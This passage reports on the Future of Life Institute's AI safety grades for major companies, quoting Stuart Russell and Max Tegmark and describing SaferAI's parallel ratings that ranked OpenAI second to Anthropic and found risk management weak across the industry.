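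OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the grade. The comments in FLI's press release were about the whole industry. Stuart Russell said that some companies were making "token efforts" but none was doing enough, and Max Tegmark called for binding safety standards like those for medicine and aircraft.

SaferAI published its own ratings of 12 companies at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) reports that SaferAI also ranked OpenAI second to Anthropic and rated risk management weak or very weak at every company. SaferAI's ranking is only partly independent support for OpenAI's rank, because FLI's panel had used SaferAI's analysis to grade the safety frameworks.
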